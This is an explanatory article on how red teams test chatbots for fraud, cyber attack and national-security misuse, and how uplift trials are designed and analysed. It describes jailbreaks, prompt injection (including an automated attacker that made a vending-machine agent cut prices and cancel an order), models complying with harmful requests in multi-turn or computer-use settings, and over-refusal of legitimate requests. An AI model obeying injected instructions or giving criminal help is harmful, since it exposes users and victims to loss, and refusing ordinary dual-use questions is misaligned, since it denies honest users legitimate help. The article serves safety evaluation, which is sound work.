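# Financial crime, cyber attack and national-security misuse of chatbots: what red teams test for

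## How chatbots came to be tested for criminal and security misuse

Red teaming an AI model means trying to make it give harmful help so that people can measure or fix the weakness. A red team may consist of outside experts, the developer's own staff, or automated systems that write hostile requests in bulk. They usually test large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These models are trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and they pick up some knowledge of nearly everything people write about, including fraud and hacking. Some red teams therefore specialise in crime and security, and test whether a model would help someone steal money, break into a computer system or damage a country's defences.

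*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and three public testing events, traces red teaming to military and cybersecurity practice, where a designated team plays the adversary. A cybersecurity red team, for example, attacks an organisation to test its defences. AI companies use the term more loosely. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that it had also applied the term to stress testing and searching for unusual edge cases. It said it was working towards clearer terms to avoid "false assurances".

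### The GPT-4 exercise of 2022–23

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outsiders to attack it the same month. In April 2023, a few weeks after the launch, the Financial Times described the exercise in *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), which drew on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers. About 50 academics and professionals had worked on the model over six months, each for between 10 and 40 hours, and most of the interviewees earned roughly $100 an hour. The testers looked for falsehoods, prejudice, dangerous chemistry and help with plagiarism. They also looked for help with financial crimes and cyber attacks, and for ways GPT-4 might compromise national security and battlefield communications. In total, they spent roughly 500 to 2,000 hours on all these subjects, at most about one person's working year.

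OpenAI listed the fields it had recruited testers from: fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. Fraud and financial crime are not on the list. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who tested whether GPT-4 could aid crimes, had a background in intelligence uses of AI and in trials of major defence systems. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers mostly had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. This looks like a real gap in testing for crime, because academics may lack a fraud investigator's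 knowledge of where offenders get stuck.

The testers saw more than one version of GPT-4. GPT-4-early had learned to follow instructions but had few safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a capable model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and limiting access. GPT-4-launch had the safeguards in place. Nathan Labenz, who tested the early version, compared it to a car without seat belts in Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*. He said such a car is needlessly dangerous, but nobody puts it on the road. Testers now deliberately ask for a similar version, called a safeguards-removed model, in which the developer has reduced or switched off the refusals or filters.

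OpenAI had contracted cybersecurity specialists to test whether GPT-4 could find, assess and exploit weaknesses in software. It could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but it did poorly at building exploits for them. The testers found that GPT-4 offered no ready-made improvement on existing methods of social engineering, which means tricking people rather than machines, because it struggled to list targets and use recent facts. It did draft realistic messages when given background on a target, and one tester used it in an ordinary phishing workflow to write emails to a company's employees. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was not vastly better than earlier models but continued a trend that might make certain steps of an attack cheaper. Lauren Kahn, who looked at attacks on military systems,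 told Murgia that the early answers were more detailed than she had expected.

OpenAI reported that the early version of GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on illegal activities and could point to websites selling illegal goods. It printed pairs of responses side by side, including one on money laundering in which GPT-4-early answered and GPT-4-launch declined. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked these pairs by hand, so they show that such answers occurred but not how often. A firmer figure came from a comparison with the previous model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, across all the forbidden categories. The side-by-side comparison does not show whether the laundering advice would have worked.

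Several generations of models have replaced GPT-4, and its weakness at building exploits is no guide to what a chatbot of 2026 can do. The GPT-4 tests now matter for their method and for an objection that one of the testers raised straight away.

Frase thought testing had to continue after the launch. Systems, she told Murgia, "behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment", and the risks would grow as more people used them. She wanted a public ledger of incidents involving language models, like the reporting systems for cybersecurity breaches and consumer fraud. Paul Röttger, another of the testers, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that it is very hard to predict what people will use these models for. Soon after the launch, OpenAI also introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as travel booking. The testers who spoke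 to Murgia were concerned about the risks of connecting language models to outside sources of knowledge. OpenAI said it had tested the plug-ins as well, but Frase's argument still holds because fifty people working to a brief cannot represent millions of users. A ledger records harm only after someone has suffered it, so it could only supplement pre-release testing.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

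A misuse test can check whether a model will comply with a harmful request, whether it can do the task, or whether its help changes what an offender can achieve. To illustrate the difference with a harmless example, suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website and, to protect its business, sets it up never to give out bread recipes.

To measure compliance, a tester asks a chatbot for a sourdough recipe in many different wordings and counts how often it provides one. It might refuse 99 times in 100. The wording that works is a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model ignore its safeguards, and once one customer has found it, others can copy it.

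A refusal does not show whether a model could have given an answer that works. Testers can find out only by getting the answer and trying it, so they want a version of the model that does not refuse. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's results on the same multiple-choice exams before and after the training stage in which human ratings steer a model towards helpful answers and, where appropriate, refusals. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. School and professional exams are very different from crime, but the result is what one would expect if such training changes how a model responds and leaves most of its knowledge intact. OpenAI drew the same conclusion about harmful content, saying that further training can alter the behaviour while the underlying capabilities "remain latent".

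Even with refusals switched off, a test can underestimate what a model can do. GPT-4 was so awkward to use before it was trained to follow instructions that OpenAI switched to a later version, GPT-4-early, for expert testing. Testers use the word elicitation for the effort to draw out everything a model can do, through better prompting, extra tools, more time and more computing. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group with early access, studied whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources unaided, and found that it could not. The tasks in the study included a phishing attack on a particular person. But the group could not train the model further for the purpose, and it did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. A failure in a capability test therefore applies only to the version tested and the amount of elicitation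 used.

Even if the chatbot's sourdough recipe works, it may add nothing to what the customer could already bake, because such recipes are in every library and on many flour packets. Testers call the difference that the model makes uplift, and they measure it against a baseline of what the person would have had anyway, usually a search engine and public material. Uplift can be zero for a correct answer, and it can be large even when no single sentence is secret. It also depends on the person, since a patient explanation of why the dough collapsed helps a beginner a good deal but adds nothing for a professional baker.

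Kahn told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, that she had been trying to find out whether anything about GPT-4 made it "a lot more dangerous than, say, Google". The 2022–23 exercise could not properly answer that question. It came closest in the work on weapons, where testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that the research went faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It did not give the number of questions or the times, and Gaulkin wrote that no rigorous testing had compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. The evidence of uplift is therefore only an informed impression, though it does come from the right comparison. A screenshot of a chatbot explaining a crime shows that the model complied once, but not whether it was more useful than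 a search engine.

### Who tests now, and how probing became measurement

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Microsoft's in-house team had tested more than 100 products by January 2025, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who said many questions remained about how to run such a team. Developers also pay specialist firms to test their models. OpenAI paid one of them, Haize Labs, for work on GPT-4o, and the firm's chief executive told Sherwood News that models need a tester free of any conflict of interest. Two government bodies test models before their public release: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National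 Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. American developers take part voluntarily. The White House finalised a framework for such tests in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The GPT-4 testers mostly typed questions and wrote down what struck them. This can uncover problems nobody had thought of, but it is expensive and a poor way to tell whether the next version of the model is better or worse. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI turns testers' findings into tests it can repeat on every new version at little cost. Testers record each finding in a set format: the request and the response, the category of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. Staff then decide whether the response breaks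 an existing policy or calls for a new one. The testers' requests are used to build a larger set, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, marks the responses. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, GPT-4 wrote many more requests modelled on the testers' own, and a GPT-4 classifier checked that the system refused or rewrote the ones it should.

The change had begun during the GPT-4 exercise. As well as using experts, OpenAI built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and used them to compare successive versions of the model during training.

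Automation has not replaced human testers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that programs that generate attacks have tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that fail. The company responded by rewarding an attacking model for differing from its earlier attempts. As models improve, Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need more specialised knowledge just to recognise a dangerous answer.

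Turning probing into measurement also has limits. Running a bank of requests and scoring the responses with a classifier measures compliance well, but measuring capability requires tasks with outcomes that someone can check, and measuring uplift requires a comparison with people who lack the model. Ahmad and colleagues have that comparison in mind when they suggest that cybersecurity testers ask where a model's abilities "meaningfully alter the risk landscape", whether through speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or the expertise an attacker needs. They don't quantify "meaningfully", and they argue that red teaming should be combined with thresholds set by someone outside the company. However often OpenAI reruns a test, it covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to include.

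## How testers choose which crimes to test and in what form

Testers take their list of crimes mainly from criminal law, the rules that developers set for their users, published classifications of harm, and reports on people whom developers have caught misusing a model. These sources overlap a good deal, but they differ in where they draw the line between harms and in whether they define the offence by what the user does or by what the model writes.

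### Laws, usage policies and taxonomies

Testers take most of their category names, such as fraud, money laundering and hacking, from criminal law, but the law makes a poor test specification. Laws vary between countries and often depend on what a person intended, which a tester can't see in a chatbot's reply. Developers also ban many legal uses. The usage policy, the rules a customer accepts before using a model, is therefore a more practical starting point.

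OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, mostly covers each harm in a line or less. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the chatbot Claude, is longer and lists particular acts. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates the current text to 12 November 2026. The two companies ban the following, among much else:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
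| Fraud | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | "fraudulent activities, schemes, scams, extortion, phishing" |
| Cyber abuse | "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" | "Discover or exploit vulnerabilities in systems, networks, or applications without authorization" |
| Military and intelligence use | "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" | "Interfere with the operation of military bases and related infrastructure" |
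| Weapons | "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" | "Develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" |

CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

The fraud rules are easy to test because a tester can read a reply and see whether it contains a scam message. OpenAI's rule on intelligence work is much harder to test, since whether a reply breaks it depends on who is asking and whether the company has approved them, and neither fact appears in the conversation. Anthropic's rules name prohibited acts, such as battlefield management, which it bans under its rules on surveillance, but the company may also agree different restrictions with government customers by contract. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argues that democratic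 societies should be able to use AI to protect people and defend critical infrastructure. A question about a port's defences could therefore be approved work for one customer and a violation for another.

Both developers also restrict who may test. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. In a beginners' guide in Indicator, the founder of Google's Content Adversarial Red Team warns that a service may ban users who test it without the developer's knowledge. Outsiders who think the developers have left a crime out of their tests may therefore need permission to test for it themselves.

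A usage policy belongs to one company, so it can't serve as a common standard. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared standard for MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Its authors include Heather Frase and Paul Röttger, who had both tested GPT-4. The paper sorts harmful content into twelve categories. Five are physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings. MLCommons still listed twelve categories on its website in 2026.

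The non-violent crimes category includes fraud, scams, money laundering and hacking, along with theft, arson, labour trafficking, drug offences and the illegal manufacture of firearms. Terrorism comes under violent crimes, and indiscriminate weapons have their own category. The definitions don't mention espionage or interference with military systems.

Because the benchmark gives one grade for all non-violent crime, a model that often helps with money laundering but refuses requests about drugs could get the same grade as one that does the reverse. Each of the benchmark's two sets of requests has 1,000 for every category, and Ghosh and colleagues list six kinds of non-violent crime. If the suppliers had divided the requests evenly among them, about 170 in each set would concern financial crime.

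The benchmark judges the chatbot's reply, not the user's request. A reply may describe a crime or give information about it, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Common knowledge is acceptable unless the user has shown malicious intent, the reasoning being that a chatbot should have roughly as much latitude as a search engine. A reply can go beyond common knowledge by disclosing something obscure or by assembling public facts into a plan of action. Such plans matter for fraud, where very little is secret and much of the work is organisation. Ghosh and colleagues caution that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm.

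### What banned accounts add

Banned accounts give developers some evidence of how criminals use chatbots, which lawyers and committees may lack when they list crimes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on these accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's output to train another).

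In one of the fraud cases, a China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to power the fake personas on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 users. The studio also hired real people for live video calls to reassure suspicious users. The case suggests testing, for example, whether a model will keep up a false identity for weeks and how many victims it lets one operator handle. Someone writing test requests from a list of crimes would probably start with a message to one victim.

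Misuse reports have changed rules and tests. When Anthropic added a section on computer and network compromise to its policy in August 2025, it cited the malware and cyber attacks described in its first threat report, from March that year. The 2026 report includes six cases of work on conventional weapons or on procurement and intelligence for them. At the same time, Anthropic published new tests of models' ability to do such work in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026).

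These reports are weak evidence of how common each crime is. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, and it can report only the offenders it caught, which leaves out careful fraudsters who never write anything suspicious. The reports are a good source of test scenarios but a poor basis for deciding how many tests to run for each crime.

### Refusal tests for most crimes, capability tests for a few

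For most of the list, including scams, testers usually check whether the model refuses. For a few severe harms, mainly cyber attack and weapons that could kill large numbers of people, they also test what the model is able to do.

Tests of what a model can do produce very different findings from tests of whether it refuses, and a model's capability can rise while its refusal rate stays the same. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), which drew on a year of work and four model releases, Anthropic compared its models with people. It judged them close to undergraduate level or better in cybersecurity and at expert level in some areas of biological knowledge, but still short of posing a substantially higher risk to national security. OpenAI also reported capability results, using capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that a player solves by retrieving a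 hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such test, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later, according to ITPro.

The main reason developers give for the split is severity. Anthropic said it focused first on biological weapons because of the potential consequences, and noted that every leading developer's safety framework mentions biological risk. Those frameworks tie extra protections to what a model can do, so developers need capability tests for the risks they cover, which they don't need for ordinary policy violations. Expense probably matters too. In an early exercise, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, and said such work needed trusted partners and strong information security because the findings were sensitive.

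There is also a practical reason to treat fraud differently. Chatbots can plainly write persuasive emails, so testers don't need an elaborate test of that ability. They need to know whether the model will write one for a scammer, which they can check fairly easily with a refusal test.

One objection to focusing on rare, severe attacks is that common crimes may do more harm in total. Ghosh and colleagues adopt the OECD's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. In an invented example, a scam that costs each victim £1,000 and succeeds 500,000 times a year costs £500 million annually. A cyber attack that would cost £10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year has an expected annual cost of £100 million. If the chance were 6%, the attack's expected cost would be higher than the scam's. The argument therefore depends heavily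 on the probability of a rare event, which nobody knows with much confidence. Money is also a poor measure of the harm from an attack that kills thousands of people.

The objection is a good reason to test fraud more thoroughly, but not to drop the tests for severe harms. Neither a refusal rate nor evidence that a model can write a scam email shows whether it can run 4,700 false identities at once. Anthropic's weapons tests show that the level of testing for a category can change. The company had already banned work on conventional weapons, and it built capability tests as it investigated people doing that work with Claude.

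### Four ways to run a test

Testers have to turn a category such as "fraud" into a specific request from a specific kind of person. The Indicator guide sets out six steps: define the harms, invent personas, write a library of requests, explore freely, group the successful attempts by type of failure, and run an optimised attack. Other testers call the personas actor profiles, meaning the kinds of offender a test assumes. Ghosh and colleagues use two. One asks outright for harmful help, and the other knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse. Their benchmark doesn't include an expert who studies each refusal and adapts, so a good grade on it is no evidence that a model would withstand one.

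**Open-ended expert probing**, the method used in the GPT-4 exercise, suits subjects whose risks testers don't yet know. Anthropic described experts spending more than 100 hours with models in a single field, partly to learn how to use them effectively. But the results are hard to compare. If one expert finds five dangerous replies in March and another finds three in June, the model may have improved, or the second expert may have been less persistent. Anthropic, like OpenAI, therefore aimed to turn the experts' findings into repeatable tests.

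**Fixed sets of harmful requests** let testers compare models by putting the same questions to each one. The MLCommons benchmark has two sets of 12,000 requests. Developers can practise on one, while Ghosh and colleagues keep the other secret so that nobody can train a model to pass it. Several language models act as a jury and mark each reply as a violation or not, and people check a small share of the marks. The organisers also keep the jury's membership secret, because a developer could otherwise use the same models as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system.

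Most grades on the MLCommons scale are relative to a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as that system, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute standard, which requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of replies, or fewer than 12 in a set of 12,000. A draft companion benchmark repeats the test with jailbreaks and measures how much worse each model performs than it does without them.

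The main benchmark ends each conversation after one reply, but real offenders keep trying. Cisco (2026), which has a commercial interest in AI security, argued that such benchmarks systematically understate the risk from repeated attempts. The misuse reports lend some support to this. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude correctly refused a request but complied after further prompting, which a one-reply test would have missed.

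**Scripted multi-turn conversations** test at which point a model stops helping, and whether it notices that a series of innocent questions has become a plan. The tester writes the messages in advance, often following the stages of a crime, and sends the same series to each model. A UK study did this using a six-stage model of fraud. Because the script is fixed, the next message may no longer make sense if the model asks an unexpected question, whereas a criminal would answer and continue. Scripted tests may therefore understate what a patient offender could get from a model.

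**Tasks for agents** test actions as well as words. An agent is a model that does a job using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic's separate guidance for agents forbids using them to make fraudulent transactions or to enter another person's account without authorisation. A tester can set up a simulated bank or computer network and check afterwards whether the money moved, which is much firmer evidence than an opinion about whether some advice would have worked.

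A model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently with tools. Anthropic disclosed in a February 2026 safety report that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in certain settings where they operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that the failures included knowingly giving small amounts of support to efforts towards chemical weapons. This shows that the models complied, but doesn't establish that their help would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. Because "elevated" is a comparison, readers also need the earlier failure rate and the number of attempts to judge how serious the change was.

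Agent tasks miss some of the ways people respond to a crime. A simulated network has no alert employee who calls the bank, and a simulated victim can't become suspicious in quite the way a person does. These tasks also take a lot of work to build, and shared standards are at an early stage. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a group still developing a standard for agent reliability.

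Testers often combine formats and then need to report the results separately. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute evaluated the model's safeguards separately, using a language model as the judge. This separation is sensible because a low score on a hacking task could mean that the model lacked the skill or that it declined to try.

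### Automated red teaming

Earlier attacking programs tended to repeat known tricks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained specifically to attack other models. The training used self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn together. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever an attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting and still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

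OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios that were not part of its training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans found one in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a second item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order.

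However, GPT-Red mostly tests for prompt injection, which is a different problem from a user asking for help with a crime. In a typical prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page, and a model reading it for a user obeys them, so the user is the victim. Prompt injection matters for financial crime because an agent with access to a bank account is worth attacking, but a model that resists every hidden instruction could still write a scam for anyone who asked.

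The same training method could in principle produce an attacker that seeks criminal advice, but its success would be hard to judge. A program can check whether a file left a computer or a price changed, but it can't easily check whether a laundering scheme would work. An attacker rewarded for replies that merely look harmful might learn to elicit convincing but useless advice.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that family, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The figure is more credible because OpenAI measured attack success on settings held back from training. However, the model had been trained against the same attacker, and a human criminal may try something else. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teams alongside the automated one.

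### When a bank and a fraudster ask the same question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how fake-invoice scams work and why employees fall for them. A bank's fraud team might want the answer for a training course, while a fraudster might want it to plan a scam. Their requests are identical, so the model can't distinguish them. Knowledge that serves both purposes is called dual-use.

If one in 1,000 people asking is a fraudster, a model that refuses the question turns away 999 honest people to inconvenience one who can probably find the same explanation in a bank's public warnings. The bank's staff also get a worse training course. Anthropic wants to keep this sort of customer, and its usage policy allows fraud detection and anti-money-laundering checks on accounts whose holders have agreed to them.

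The MLCommons rules would allow a general explanation of how a fraud works, but not a plan for defrauding a particular company, since the general explanation is common knowledge and testers give ambiguous requests the benefit of the doubt. This distinction works for simple requests, but a company's fraud-prevention team may also want a realistic fake invoice to test its own employees, and the same invoice would be just as useful to a criminal.

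Looking for bad intentions in a request is of limited use. In discussing biology, Anthropic pointed out that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated offender, because capable offenders make their requests look legitimate. It concluded that a filter can't both permit beneficial uses and prevent harmful ones when it can't identify the user's intent. Refused users can also turn to other models. One platform in the biology cases automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

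In some fields, developers check who the user is. Anthropic lets security researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program and has a similar scheme for the life sciences. ITPro reported that OpenAI planned a system of trusted partners for its latest cyber models. Verification might suit a bank's fraud team, which is easy to identify, but it would do little for a pensioner who wants to know whether an odd invoice is genuine.

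A red team that counts only harmful replies will miss the harm done by refusing legitimate requests. On the MLCommons scale, a chatbot that refused every request would commit no violations and earn an "Excellent". Testers can measure over-refusal by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many the model refuses. OpenAI ran such tests on the models it had hardened with GPT-Red and said that the improvement had not come from refusing legitimate requests, but it gave no refusal rates.

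## What counts as meaningful uplift

Refusing a question about fraud has a cost for honest users, which is worth bearing only if an answer would have helped a criminal. Testers estimate that help by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only the baseline:

*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline alone*

If 20% of people complete a task with a search engine and 30% complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide the success rate with the model by the rate without it, which gives a ratio of 1.5 here. A ratio of 1 would mean the model made no difference.

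The ratio works for any measure, so a tester can compare a rise in marks with a rise in speed. But it can mislead, because it is 2 both for a rise from 1% to 2%, which adds one success per hundred people, and for a rise from 40% to 80%, which adds forty. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and want such cases to get the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable when many people with the model succeed. In a small trial, though, one lucky success among 60 people with the model would trigger this warning, and the true success rate without the model could be as high as about 5% even if nobody in a comparison group of 60 succeeded. Testers should therefore publish both success rates, whichever summary they prefer.

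"Uplift" has no agreed meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, lists some conflicting definitions. The research institute RAND has counted any improvement in what people can do with AI, while AISI uses the term for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, which involves no people. A reader who sees "low uplift" in a company's safety report needs to check which comparison the company made.

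### How the set-up changes the answer

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed concerned worst-case misuse. The interviews show that the result depends heavily on decisions researchers make before anyone uses the model.

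One of those decisions is the actor profile. Beginners often have more to gain than experts, but not if only an expert can spot the model's mistakes. Skill with chatbots matters as well. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for a novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can't recruit working criminals, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and incentives.

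The baseline is just as important. Some of the trials allowed the comparison group only a basic internet search, while others provided human experts or alternative software. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, points out that a search engine is no longer an AI-free baseline, because search companies have built AI into their results. People in the comparison group can also use a chatbot at home when they are supposed to be working without one. Both problems tend to make the measured uplift too small.

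A developer might instead compare a new model with the chatbots people already have. This fairly measures what one release adds, but it can hide a gradual change. Suppose 10% of people succeed with a search engine alone, and four successive models raise the figure to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each release adds only five points, but the fourth model is 20 points above the original baseline. One of Paskov's interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. Reporting uplift over both the original baseline and the previous model would avoid it.

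Researchers must also decide whether success means getting a correct answer, writing a better plan, finishing one stage of a crime or completing all of it. Another interviewee warned that a study of one route can't rule out uplift on the others. For harmful tasks, researchers often have to use a safer proxy and then show that success on it predicts success on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. That is a low bar, since it could leave up to three-quarters unexplained.

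They also recommend testing the model on its own. Suppose 10% of people succeed unaided, 20% succeed with the model, and the model working alone succeeds 40% of the time. A trial that compared only the two groups of people would find an uplift of 10 points, but would miss that an offender could do better by letting the model work alone.

The length of a trial can raise or lower the measured uplift. In an afternoon, perhaps 5% of people would finish a task without a model and 25% with one. In a month, the figures might be 60% and 65%, because most people would find the answer on their own by then. The uplift would fall from 20 points to 5, even though saving a month may be what a criminal wants. But a longer trial also gives people time to learn to use the model well, which can raise the uplift. One interviewee complained that companies' published summaries often don't make clear whether participants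 had a day or a week.

Researchers can test a model with its safeguards on or off, but a trial with them on may find no uplift because the model refused. They need to keep the setting they choose fixed throughout the trial. One of Paskov's interviewees, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that what appeared to be the same public model refused far more often after an update.

### What a trial of 120 people can show

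In a hypothetical trial, 6 of 60 people complete a task with a search engine, and 12 of another 60 complete it with the model. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, an uplift of 10 percentage points.

Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if the trial were repeated with new people, is the square root of (0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 60) + (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval of about −3 to +23 points. The interval for the ratio is about 0.8 to 5, so the model may have made people slightly worse at the task or several times better.

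Even if the model really doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance would require about 200 people in each group. Few trials are that large, and the median number of participants in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110.

A gap between the groups is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the model made no difference. Significance doesn't measure practical importance. With 50,000 people in each group, a rise in the success rate from 10% to 10.5% would be significant, but half a point might be trivial for a petty scam and serious for an attack on a hospital's computers. Statistics can't determine how much harm is acceptable, so researchers or regulators have to choose the smallest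 effect that matters, preferably before they see the data.

The opposite error is to treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. Researchers set a margin in advance and claim safety only if the evidence rules out a larger effect. With a margin of 5 points, the invented trial would fail this test because its interval extends to +23. The trial would not support a claim that the model is dangerous or a claim that it is safe.

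Researchers disagree about which error to guard against most. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level for new claims, 0.5% instead of 5%, on the grounds that false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. The invented trial would need about 330 people in each group for a 95% chance of detection, about 340 for the stricter significance level with an 80% chance of detection, and about 500 to meet both demands.

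Vaccaro's priority seems right for a developer testing a model before release, because a false alarm can lead to a second trial, while a missed danger reaches the public. The stricter standard makes more sense for a researcher who wants to claim that chatbots have made criminals more capable.

The necessary size of a trial also depends heavily on the effect researchers want to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. About 30 people in each group would give a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50%. But a fivefold threshold looks far too high for fraud, where a doubling of successful scams would already be serious.

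Researchers can at least state their result precisely, rather than claim that "the model doubles criminal success." Following a template in the *Principles and Guidelines*, they might write that among beginners attempting the invented task, one day of access to the model changed the success rate by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% interval −3 to +23) compared with a search engine alone. They would add that the finding may not apply to other people, tasks or models.

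*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for studying how uplift works and how different people use AI systems, which may be a better goal than a yes-or-no verdict. A fraud study of this kind might record where beginners get stuck and whether the model helps them get past that point. This would help developers design safeguards, but they would still need a rule for deciding whether to release the model.

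### Success per attempt and total harm

The calculations so far treat a crime as one attempt by one person, but many frauds depend on volume. Suppose a fraudster makes 1,000 attempts and 1% succeed, so he has 10 victims. With a model, he makes 20,000 attempts. They are less convincing and only 0.5% succeed, but he now has 100 victims. A tester who measured only success per attempt would report that it had halved and miss the tenfold rise in victims.

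Lower costs could explain the change. If an attempt costs £2 in labour without the model and 10p with it, a fraudster who spends £2,000 can make 20,000 attempts instead of 1,000. If his victims rise from 10 to 100, his cost per victim falls from £200 to £20.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, provide a way to separate these effects. They estimate the expected annual harm from a type of cyber attack by multiplying four factors:

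*number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

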